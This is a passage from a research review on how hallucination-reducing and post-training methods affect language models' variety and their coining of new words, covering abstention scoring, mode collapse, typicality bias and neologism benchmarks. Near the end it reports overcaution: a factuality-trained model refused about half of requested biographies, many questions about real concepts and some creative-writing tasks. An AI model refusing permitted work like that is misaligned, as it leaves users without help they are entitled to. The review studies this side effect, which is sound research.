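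Unseen words also belong to this uncertain tail. Suppose 0.5% of a model's uses of *-ness* are in unseen words, and repetition moves two-fifths of that probability to familiar words. The rate falls to 0.3%, even though nobody has judged any new word to be false. This is the clearest way reducing hallucination could suppress coinage as a side effect, but it remains a hypothesis. Miao and Kearns didn't measure new words, and they built their biographies from fixed lists of names, jobs and other details. They do warn that too much repetition could harm a model's ability to generalize.

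Ordinary post-training can also reduce calibration. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off for reducing hallucination, consistent with their theory. However, the test measured only the probabilities of the options A to D, so it can't show whether rare words became rarer.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

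Calibrating a model's confidence means teaching it when to answer and when to say "I don't know". Most tests discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for it. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know".

They propose giving the model a confidence threshold t as part of the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

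p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 and should abstain. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioral calibration for making this choice correctly at every threshold.

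This rule does not discourage invention as such, and Kalai and colleagues make an exception for requested fiction. If a user asks for ten new words for kinds of rain, a model gains nothing by abstaining.

The rule becomes a problem if a grader might mistake a new word for an error. Suppose a plainly worded answer has a 95% chance of being marked right, and a coined word lowers that to 93%. The coined word then lowers the expected score by 0.02/(1 − t) points, which is 0.02 under ordinary grading, where t is 0, and 0.2 when t is 0.9. As the threshold rises, a model has a stronger incentive to use words that no grader would question. GRPO, the training algorithm that Wang and colleagues used, rescales scores within each group of answers, so it would cancel this increase in groups without abstentions. The increase could still matter in groups where some of the answers are abstentions.

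A new word is riskier in a long answer. Kalai and colleagues' theory counts a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say it would be more natural to consider degrees of hallucination. Under this all-or-nothing rule, much as under the strict grounding rewards, an answer would be penalized as wrong for one misjudged coinage, however good the rest was.

Kalai and colleagues propose this rule for evaluations and don't train a model with it. The closest training evidence comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose contradiction-only reward also lets a model abstain without a penalty. Training with that reward did little harm to general answers, but none of their tests measured the coining of new words, so the effect on invention is still unknown.

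### Avoiding errors while covering a whole language

Another branch of theory asks whether a model can avoid all errors and still be able to produce everything valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, define a language as an infinite set of valid strings, and treat any string outside it as a hallucination. The model sees random valid strings from one language on a list of candidates, but isn't told which language it is. As the number of examples grows, it should achieve two things:

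- Consistency: every string it can produce is valid and wasn't among the examples.
- Breadth: it can produce every valid string that wasn't among the examples.

They prove that for most lists of candidates, no model in a broad class can achieve both. The class includes models that predict the next token.

In an invented example, each string is the word *grandmother* with some number of *great-* prefixes, followed by any number of exclamation marks. The first candidate language allows at most one *great-*, the second allows at most two, and so on, and a final candidate has no limit. Suppose the longest chain the model has seen has seven prefixes. The model hallucinates if it can write eight and the limit is seven, but it misses infinitely many valid strings if it stops at seven and there is no limit. If it then sees a string with eight, the same problem arises at nine.

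The impossibility result assumes that the model is trained only on valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that consistency and breadth are compatible for any countable list of candidates if the training data also includes strings marked as invalid. In the example, learning that eight is invalid would rule out every language that allows eight or more. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback during post-training could supply this information. Factuality training provides such feedback, but it helps only if the labels are right. A checker that rejects every unattested word would teach the model a smaller language than the real one.

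A model can also aim for partial breadth. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank valid strings by plausibility or simplicity and ask what share of the top-ranked strings a model eventually writes. An earlier algorithm guarantees a share of one-half while making no errors after some point. No algorithm can guarantee more, because an opponent who supplies the examples can present the other half before the model writes it.

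Ganju and colleagues add a deadline for each string. They prove that on some lists of languages, any model that eventually stops making errors can end up with a share of zero, however late the deadlines are. A model that may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks toward zero can get back to one-half if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. In the *grandmother* example, a model that occasionally tries an eighth *great-* before seeing one will sometimes be wrong, but it will also sometimes meet the deadline.

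There is a limit to how fast the error rate can fall. If the string ranked i has a deadline of i², the rate after t outputs can't fall faster than about 1/√t. At exactly 1/√t, errors would become rarer but their total would keep growing, from 100 in the first 10,000 outputs to 1,000 in the first million.

These results are a reason not to demand that a model never be wrong, but breadth in this sense is very different from the ability to coin a good word. The set of valid strings is fixed from the start, so an unseen string is one that the examples left out. An eighth *great-* counts for as much as a word that people have needed for years. A coinage such as *sendspotting* counts as a hallucination if it isn't already in the language, however apt it is.

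Kalavasis and colleagues' definition of breadth also requires only that the model could produce a string, not that it is likely to. Ordinary language models give every string some probability, so they already have full breadth and fail only on consistency. The ranking that Ganju and colleagues use gives more weight to likelihood, but it gives the most plausible strings the earliest deadlines. A striking coinage would probably rank low, and a model could reach the best possible share without ever producing it.

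## How post-training makes text more predictable

Assistants usually write more predictably than the base models they come from, whereas a model that matched human text would use rare and new words about as often as people do. In mode collapse, a model keeps producing a few typical outputs when many others would serve as well. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B complete the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times each. The base model's completions varied widely in meaning, while the chat model's formed tight clusters. When Mohammadi steered the chat model away from its usual output, it returned to it. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the clusters, since there are many accurate ways to describe Hopper.

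Low perplexity can be a training goal, a sampling preference or a rater's taste. Only the last two count against rare wording as such.

### Three uses of low perplexity

Pretraining minimizes the surprisal of human text, which pushes a model to give rare words their true frequency. Suppose people use a certain rare word once in every 10,000 opportunities. If the model gives the word probability q, the average surprisal of the choice between that word and everything else is

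−0.0001·log q − 0.9999·log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.0001. The loss rises if q is too high or too low, and it becomes infinite if q is zero.

SFT uses the same loss, so its effect on variety depends on the example answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by collision, the probability that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. They prove that

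|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where C(p) is the collision probability for the source of the examples, C(q) is the model's, and the KL divergence is the model's excess surprisal over the best possible fit. A model that fits the examples almost perfectly therefore can't be much more repetitive than their source. The guarantee is weak for long answers, because excess surprisal adds up. An excess of only 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens, and the bound then allows any difference at all.

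A sampling preference works differently, because it acts on a token's probability regardless of its meaning. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Any temperature below 1 therefore shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones. The truncated sampling that Lee and colleagues tested also penalizes a word just for being improbable.

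Raters with a typicality bias, meaning a preference for familiar text, can also make a model's output more predictable. Training on their preferences changes the model's weights, so the effect carries over from one request to the next, unlike a temperature setting, which a user can change each time.

### From a rater's taste to a narrower model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, show how this bias could cause mode collapse. They model the score an answer receives as

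r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and the second term is a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely. The size of the bonus depends on α. (They also include an error term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.)

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). The bonus contributes exp((α/β)·log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers gives

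π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good answers have the same quality factor, so their relative probabilities depend only on their reference probabilities raised to the power γ. If α is positive, γ is greater than one.

Suppose the reference model gives two equally good opening lines probabilities of 90% and 10%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, which squares the odds and changes the probabilities to about 98.8% and 1.2%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect on these two options. If γ is 3, the rarer opening's probability falls to 0.14%.

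If both openings were equally accurate, a reward for accuracy alone would leave these odds at 90 to 10, but typicality bias favors the more familiar opening.

Mode collapse can also occur without typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that, with no KL penalty, a model can maximize its reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer. A weak penalty allows nearly the same behavior. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies its relative odds by about 7 when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01.

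### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. Each standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons did not control for correctness, and one of the datasets used ratings from GPT-4.

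A muddled answer can be as correct as a clear one, but it will probably be less typical and less helpful. Some of the estimated bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured α using the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens and a β of 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives a γ of about 1.06 rather than 6.7. The coinage *sendspotting* in the earlier example added about 7.5 nats of surprisal. In a 100-token answer, this bias would multiply the odds of the version with the coinage, relative to an equally good plain version, by about 0.65, which is a noticeable reduction but far too small to rule out new words.

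The timing of the collapse also suggests that raters' taste is only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model continue poems, and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came during SFT, before the model was trained on any preference pairs.

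### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks the model for several answers, typically five, with a probability for each. The user can also ask for answers from the tails of the distribution, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers.

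When asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanishes. With Verbalized Sampling, its stories were about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses mid-song. Across the creative-writing tasks, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for the probability of each answer. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all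 the answers.

The extra variety came with little loss of accuracy. On 300 short factual questions, the models' top answers were right 31.0% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 32.9% with Verbalized Sampling. Zhang and colleagues also tested 40 questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state. Over 100 responses to each question, the models gave 67% of the possible right answers with Verbalized Sampling, up from 10% with an ordinary prompt, while the share of correct responses fell from 100% to 96%. The models therefore still had much of the variety that they rarely showed, and most of it was accurate, although naming more states makes responses more diverse without making them novel.

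### Following two models through training

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured predictability directly at each stage of training in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The version from each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then measured each story's surprisal under the other family's base model, given the writing prompt. A second measure, familiarity, is a story's surprisal under its own family's final model minus its surprisal under that family's base model. A negative value means that training made such stories more familiar to the family.

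| Family | Stage | Surprisal per token, other family's base model | Familiarity measure (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Base | 1.915 nats | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 | SFT | −9.2% | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 | DPO | −7.0% | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 | Final | −7.7% | −0.581 |
| Zephyr | Base | 2.105 nats | +0.243 |
| Zephyr | SFT | −24.9% | −0.139 |
| Zephyr | DPO (final) | −24.0% | −0.325 |

SFT lowered the perplexity of OLMo-2's stories from about 6.8 to 5.7 and of Zephyr's from about 8.2 to 4.9. Almost all of the drop came at this stage, as did most of the drop for the Tülu poems. DPO made the stories no more predictable to the other family's base model, but much more predictable to their own family's final model. This suggests that SFT taught a generally predictable style and DPO added a style specific to the model family. Part of the DPO effect is automatic for stories from the base and final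 models, because a model assigns high probability to its own writing. OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories come from neither of these models, and they still show a large shift.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether models that write predictably come to prefer predictable writing when they act as judges. Such a preference could reinforce the narrowing if these models were used to score others. Each version chose the better story in 200 pairs written by the other model family. By the researchers' best estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. With only ten prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

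This concerns a different kind of judge, so it doesn't contradict the evidence of typicality bias in human raters. It is also weak evidence about more capable judges such as GPT-4.1, which Wang and colleagues used to score creative writing after training with grounding rewards.

The wording of the question mattered much more. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check, although both base models passed. Zephyr's SFT version chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. An experiment that uses a small trained model to rate creativity could therefore count nonsense as creative.

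### Whether less predictable stories are better

Some of the drop in surprisal may be an improvement, because base models often write incoherently. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories from the final Zephyr model without making them worse, using three methods:

- Asking the model for a response with a probability below 10% did not make its stories less predictable. They tended toward melodrama, with apocalypses and last phone calls.
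- Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased surprisal by 0.77 nats per token. In a blind reading of four pairs, the high-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the ordinary ones all scored 5. One story described a river on a map and then asked why it was missing from the map.
- Choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories gave a gap of 0.18 nats per token. Two of the four such stories in the blind reading scored 1 and 2, but another scored 4.5, and the raters found it both better and more creative than its partner.

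The first result shows a limit of Verbalized Sampling. A model can give five different answers that are all predictable, so more diversity does not necessarily mean more surprising wording. However, this test used a small model and one story per prompt, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from Verbalized Sampling.

The blind reading involved only eight pairs, and the two researchers did the rating themselves. Still, its result is consistent with ratings that Saakyan and colleagues collected from professional writers, who didn't consider most rare expressions creative.

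### What happens in longer fiction and poetry

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared post-trained fiction with human writing. They cut off human stories partway through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. The last version had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning rewards for answers that a program can check. These are the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*:

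| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The first row measures how much the shifts in meaning between consecutive sentences vary in size. Human writers stay on a subject for a while and then jump, whereas the trained models move in more even steps. The emotional range also changed, with the share of sentences expressing conflict falling from 47% for the base model to 7.5% after RLVR. In the human continuations, the share was about 20%.

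The base model is a poor standard for what training should preserve. Its style varied six times as much as that of the human stories, and its continuations had more than twice as much conflict. SFT brought the variation in style close to the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half that level. Some of the lost variety was excess, but the model after DPO was too uniform and further from human style than the base model. The researchers also prompted the base and SFT models differently, so training may not account for all of the difference between them.

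In this study, DPO caused a larger share of the loss of variety than it did in the stories by OLMo-2 and Zephyr. When the model wrote five continuations of the same opening, their variation in style fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO. Which stage reduces variety most seems to depend on the model, its training data and the measure.

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) studied repetition in a much larger sample of 1.1 million poems from 16 instruction-tuned models, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word *light* in more than 40% of its poems. Models in the Ministral 3 series began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of content words accounted for 46% to 62% of word occurrences, compared with 25% in a collection of 1,442 human poems. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap,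 because a larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words.

Even the model with the narrowest range rhymed 3,794 different words, and Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy" rather than incapable. This is consistent with the variety that Verbalized Sampling recovers. They didn't test any base models, though, so we can't tell from their results how much of the repetition came from post-training.

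Some of the habits were specific to one model family. The word *plea* appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Gemma 3 models, but in no more than 2% of those by any other model. Particular training examples are a likelier cause than a general preference for familiar text, which should push different models toward similar words. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and David Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

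### Evidence that fine-tuning can increase variety

If training examples can teach narrow habits, varied examples should be able to undo them. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on human answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level.

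This makes it unlikely that SFT inherently narrows writing. OLMo-2 and Zephyr may have become more predictable during SFT because the example answers they were trained on were predictable. But survey answers and short programs are much simpler than stories, and matching the variety of existing answers doesn't require inventing anything new.

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report that instruction tuning can increase novelty. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, small models whose pretraining data is public. For each output, they searched that data for the passages closest in meaning and treated low similarity as novelty. To avoid counting errors as novel, they used only correct answers to mathematical and factual questions, along with rewritten texts that were close enough to a reference. The instruction-tuned models generally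 scored as more novel than the base models, most clearly for SmolLM2.

One of their examples casts doubt on the filter. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it isn't harmful, while the instruction-tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored as far more novel. The reference answer is that gum passes through, so the more novel answer appears to be less accurate. The search also covered only pretraining data, so an answer copied from the instruction-tuning examples could count as new.

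Even if the result is right, it concerns novelty and not diversity, so it is compatible with mode collapse.

### How much of the narrowing comes from factuality training

None of these studies varied a factuality reward, so they can't show how much of the narrowing comes from such rewards. Li and colleagues say their design can't separate the possible causes, which include raters' tastes, the style of the example answers and the pressure to give checkable answers.

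The indirect evidence points mostly to causes other than factuality training. Zhang and colleagues found typicality bias among answers with equal correctness ratings, and their prompting method recovered variety with little loss of accuracy. In both OLMo studies, the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers barely narrowed the writing. That stage is the closest thing to an accuracy reward in these experiments, but checking answers with a program is different from checking every claim in an essay. It also came after SFT and DPO, when much of the variety had already gone, so the same reward might have had a larger effect earlier.

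Factuality training could still contribute to predictability through its examples. If a developer chooses example answers for their accuracy and most of them read like an encyclopedia, SFT will teach that style along with the facts.

Typicality bias could also affect human ratings of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to find text more truthful when it is easy to process. If raters mark familiar wording as more correct, a reward based on their ratings will include the same bonus for likely text and have the same narrowing effect. Comparing answers with equal correctness ratings can't reveal this, because the bias would be in the ratings. Researchers could test for it by having experts verify a set of answers, then checking whether ordinary raters judge the more predictable ones to be more accurate.

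A reward based on retrieved documents avoids this bias, though it may penalize unusual wording as unsupported. Wang and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-4B that differ only in their rewards, so comparing them could show the total effect. An unrelated base model could score the surprisal of each version's stories, and human readers could judge whether the less predictable ones were good.

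## Coined words in model output

Recent models readily coin words when asked to, even though training that favors predictable text should strongly discourage new words, which are among the least predictable things a model can write. How often models coin words unprompted is less clear, and none of the studies of coined words compares models trained with and without a factuality reward.

### Why new words look improbable

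In *NEO-BENCH*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) replaced a recent English word with a blank in each of 422 passages. They filled the blank with the original word, with a familiar substitute that also fit, and with each of 5,000 common words, then ranked the results by perplexity. On average, the new words ranked 463rd and the familiar substitutes 45th. The new words still ranked above about nine-tenths of the common words, so the models treated them as fitting the context to some degree, but much less than the familiar substitutes.

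Tokenization explains part of the gap. A familiar word is often a single token, while a model has to assemble a new one from fragments, each of which lowers the word's probability. If a word takes four tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, the whole word has a probability of 1 in 160,000. With the LLaMA tokenizer, tokens averaged 2.36 characters in new words for new things, 2.98 in new combinations of familiar parts and 3.24 in old words with new senses. This helps explain why their perplexities fall in the same order. Fragmentation isn't the whole explanation, because the reported averages imply that even old words with new senses, which need no unusual tokens, ranked about 200th or worse.

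Post-training widened the gap, with instruction-tuned models ranking the new words an average of 125 places lower than their base models did. A general change in perplexity can't explain this, because the ranking compares words within the same passage, and the new words fell relative to ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training on dialogue makes uncommon wording less desirable, but they didn't test which part of the training was responsible.

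A model can still produce new words even when they have a low probability. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?*, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early base model, produced words that weren't in its training data. Most of these words were well formed.

### Building words from given parts

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) compared the coinages of 21 models with Korean words that people had recently coined. They scored each model only on words it had failed to define, which makes it less likely that the model had memorized the answer.

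In the single-model task, a model receives the parts people used to build a word and has to combine them. An English equivalent would be combining *breakfast* and *lunch* into *brunch*. The 13 proprietary models produced the exact human word 37% of the time on average, and the eight open-weight models 11%. Adding a description of the word's meaning made almost no difference.

The same parts can make several good words, so Kim and colleagues also compared how the words were formed. Compounding joins whole words, derivation adds an affix, blending joins fragments of words, and abbreviation usually keeps initial syllables. The Korean word *gapbunssa*, for a sudden awkward silence, abbreviates three words to one syllable each.

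For 25 words with a known origin, they also simulated the community in which the word arose. Four copies of one model play members of a group chat, and a host gives them twelve situations to discuss. In one situation, the members share which Buddhist-style goods sold well at a fair and how young customers reacted. The instructions describe the concept and note that it has no fixed name, but don't ask anyone to invent one. Afterwards, each copy separately reports whether a name arose and what it was. The session counts as a success if at least two copies report the same name.

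| Who coined the word | Same mechanism as the human word | Share of abbreviations |
|---|---|---|
| One model, given the parts | 82% | 12% |
| One model, given only the concept | 43–45% | 7% |
| Four copies in a group chat | 48% | 32% |
| People | – | 16% |

Most of the drop from 82% to 48% comes from withholding the parts rather than from working in a group. A lone model given only the concept matched the human mechanism about as rarely as the groups did.

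The groups' frequent use of abbreviations is harder to dismiss. Kim and colleagues suggest it may reflect a pressure to shorten what people say often, but the groups also received different instructions from the lone model. The lone model received only the concept, while the groups also received a sentence about ways of forming Korean words, which mentioned abbreviation. When the researchers changed that sentence to describe only ways of shortening, abbreviations rose from 32% to 44% of the names.

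These comparisons measure resemblance to human coinages, not creativity. A group that finds a better but different name gets no credit for it, and nobody rated whether the names were apt. With GPT-5.6 Sol, groups produced the human word exactly or nearly in 9 of 19 sessions, though partial memory of the word could explain some of those.

### A default that a prompt can change

Left to converse, the groups rarely coined anything. Kim and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt on three models:

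- With the conversation alone, 8–24% of sessions produced a shared name.
- With personalities for the group members and a description of how the community talks, 38–84% did.
- With a further sentence pointing out that Korean speakers can form new words, and listing the usual methods, 88–94% did.

Rates vary a good deal between runs at the low end. Three runs of Claude Sonnet 5, given only the conversation, had rates from 8% to 29%. But the increase is far too large to be noise. The final question didn't create it either, since in 97% of the proprietary models' successful sessions, at least two copies had already used the name in the chat.

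Each model's weights were the same under all three prompts, so the models could already coin words but didn't do so by default. Zhang and colleagues similarly recovered variety by asking for several answers with probabilities. The reminder doesn't favor any particular method of forming words, but it strongly suggests that a new word would be welcome.

Newer proprietary models also coined words more often. With the full prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo never produced a shared name, while GPT-4o did so 20% of the time, GPT-5 86% and GPT-5.6 Sol 100%. Proprietary models from 2025 and 2026 ranged from 65% to 100%. Open-weight models ranged from 0% to 60% with no clear trend. The researchers tested each model on at most 25 concepts and excluded words it already knew, so the set differed between models. On the 15 concepts that remained for every model, six recent proprietary models still produced a shared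 name 93–100% of the time.

For the weakest open models, the shared name was often a descriptive phrase rather than a single word. When the researchers required a single short word, the rate for one version of EXAONE, a Korean model, fell from 60% to 32%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell only from 100% to 89%.

These results don't show what effect factuality training had. A prompt can change a model's default behavior whatever its cause, including raters' typicality bias, the style of the example answers or a reward for supported claims. It's also unclear whether 8–24% is low, because no human groups went through the same simulation, and a model that matched human text would rarely coin words.

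The rise across generations doesn't show whether factuality training suppresses coinage either. Even if the newer models had more of this training and still coined words on request, their greater general capability could have outweighed any suppression. A better experiment would run the simulation on one model before and after factuality training. It should include the version without a reminder, since nearly every group succeeds with the reminder, which could hide a change in the model's default behavior.

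### Slang from people and from models

Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared entries from the Online Slang Dictionary with slang made up by GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. When free to produce either kind, the models produced far more new words than new senses of existing words, while the dictionary had a more even mix. Wu and Sun write in one sentence that GPT-4o produced only 3 coinages in 1,000 attempts, which contradicts their chart and conclusion. They probably meant 3 reused words.

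This preference doesn't contradict the reluctance of the Korean groups, because the slang prompt explicitly called for novel usages. The dictionary is also an awkward comparison, since it records slang that people adopted, and people given the same prompt might invent more words too. The models didn't always follow the prompt. GPT-4o's sample entries include *doomscroll* with its usual meaning, endlessly scrolling through bad news.

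Wu and Sun used a program to split each coined word into segments, and counted words with more segments as more complex. For compounds, they also measured the distance between numerical representations of the word's meaning and its parts' meanings, and treated words with a smaller distance as more coherent. For reused words, they used a similar measure of the distance between the new sense and the existing senses, and treated a larger distance as more novel.

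| Source | Segments per coinage | Distance from parts' meanings | Distance of new sense from old senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (dictionary) | 2.03 | 1.286 | 1.141 |
| GPT-4o, given a dictionary definition | 2.44 | 1.277 | 1.231 |
| GPT-4o, choosing its own meaning | 2.63 | 1.250 | 1.226 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.70 | 1.290 | 1.222 |

GPT-4o's coinages had more segments than people's, and Llama's had fewer. More segments don't necessarily make a better word, though. The program split one of GPT-4o's most complex coinages, *sploodlekabob* (a delightful combination of foods), into five segments.

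The differences in coherence are small. If the representations have a length of 1, as is usual for this kind of model, unrelated meanings would be about 1.41 apart. The averages for people and for GPT-4o's own meanings then correspond to cosine similarities of 0.17 and 0.22. Wu and Sun conclude that GPT-4o prefers coherent words while people are more playful, but these numbers support only a slight tendency.

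An appendix table reverses the main table's labels, listing *twirlpluck*, with a distance of 1.432, as highly coherent and *gorkflump*, with 1.154, as barely coherent. The formula measures distance, so higher values should mean less coherence, as in the main table. Yet *twirlpluck* means an elegant swirling movement, and most readers would see the connection with *twirl*. The measure may miss some obvious relationships.

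The two models also coined words differently. GPT-4o's mix of compounds and blends was fairly close to the dictionary's, with a lean toward compounds, especially when it was given a definition. Llama used both less often. When reusing existing words, both models changed the meaning more than people did on average, but people's changes varied more, from barely different senses to very distant ones.

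Inventing new words didn't make the output diverse. At ordinary sampling settings, only 353 of 1,000 attempts by GPT-4o gave a unique combination of word and meaning. More random sampling raised the figure to 765. Llama used its coinage *flumplen* so often in its definitions that the word was among the main words in three of the five topics a statistical analysis found in them. GPT-4o also coined *snurfle*, another of those main words.

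Both models also favored pleasant subjects such as energy, laughter and surprise, whereas sex and profanity were prominent in the human slang. Wu and Sun suspect that training against offensive content is responsible. If they're right, post-training can narrow the range of subjects a model coins words for without reducing the number of words it coins, and it can do so for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

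Fine-tuning can change how a model coins words. Llama's coinages averaged 1.70 segments before fine-tuning, about 2.0 after training on GPT-4o's coinages, and 1.81 after training on the dictionary's. Example answers can therefore make a model's new words more elaborate. A factuality dataset without coinages might have the opposite effect, although the study didn't test that.

### Treating a new term as an error

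Factuality training could also affect how a model responds to words its users invent. Some tests reward models for declining to explain things that don't exist. *HalluLens* (2025) tests models on made-up names, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and counts any information in the answer as a hallucination.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) does this on a larger scale, with 62,411 invented terms and names. Some contain blends such as *entermolecule*, from *enteric* and *macromolecule*, formed much as people form new words. A term counts as nonexistent if it doesn't occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so a new coinage would generally count as nonexistent too.

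It makes sense to penalize a model that gives a place of discovery for something nobody has discovered, but the penalty could teach the model to reject unfamiliar terms in general. Across eight models, abstention on nonexistent terms correlated strongly with abstention on rare real terms (0.78) but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). A newly coined word would also be rare, so models might abstain on it too.

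Many models still treat invented terms as real. Among six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full benchmark, the share of answers that did so ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. A model can also give a useful reply that counts as abstention, for example by breaking an unfamiliar term into its parts and guessing at a meaning.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) show that factuality training can make a model reject more unfamiliar terms. They took example answers and removed claims that the base model, Qwen3-4B, couldn't consistently recall. If too little remained, they replaced the answer with a refusal. They compared a model trained on the edited answers with one trained on the originals.

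The new examples raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36% to 56%, but the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. On a test with equal numbers of real and invented concepts, it refused 66% of questions about the invented ones, up from 44%. The precision and recall figures imply that it also refused about 27% of questions about the real ones, up from about 12%.

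It also refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, most of them creative-writing tasks. The method may have directly taught the model to refuse these. It requires the base model to recall the literary form, such as the line structure of a haiku, and if the base model can't, the example answer to a request for a poem could be a refusal. On the remaining prompts, the two models followed instructions about equally well, but the test didn't measure whether the writing was inventive.

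Another method avoided this side effect. Becker and colleagues checked the base model's answers against Wikipedia and kept the supported claims. The resulting model refused 39% of questions about invented concepts and about 12% of those about real ones, so it was no more likely than the ordinary model to reject unfamiliar terms. Its accuracy improved less, with 42% of claims in biographies supported.

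These tests present terms without explaining them. No published test appears to measure how often a model rejects a term that the user has just defined. The Korean results give some reason for optimism, because context helped the models. For words that appeared after their training data ended, the proprietary models gave a correct definition 11% of the time from the word alone and 31% after seeing it in one sentence.

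Researchers could test the effect of factuality training directly by giving the same passages to models with and without it. Each passage would define a new term and then ask a question that uses it. Researchers could count how often each model calls the term a mistake, replaces it with a familiar word or declines to answer, and check whether labelling the term as new changes these counts.

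## Metaphors and unusual framings

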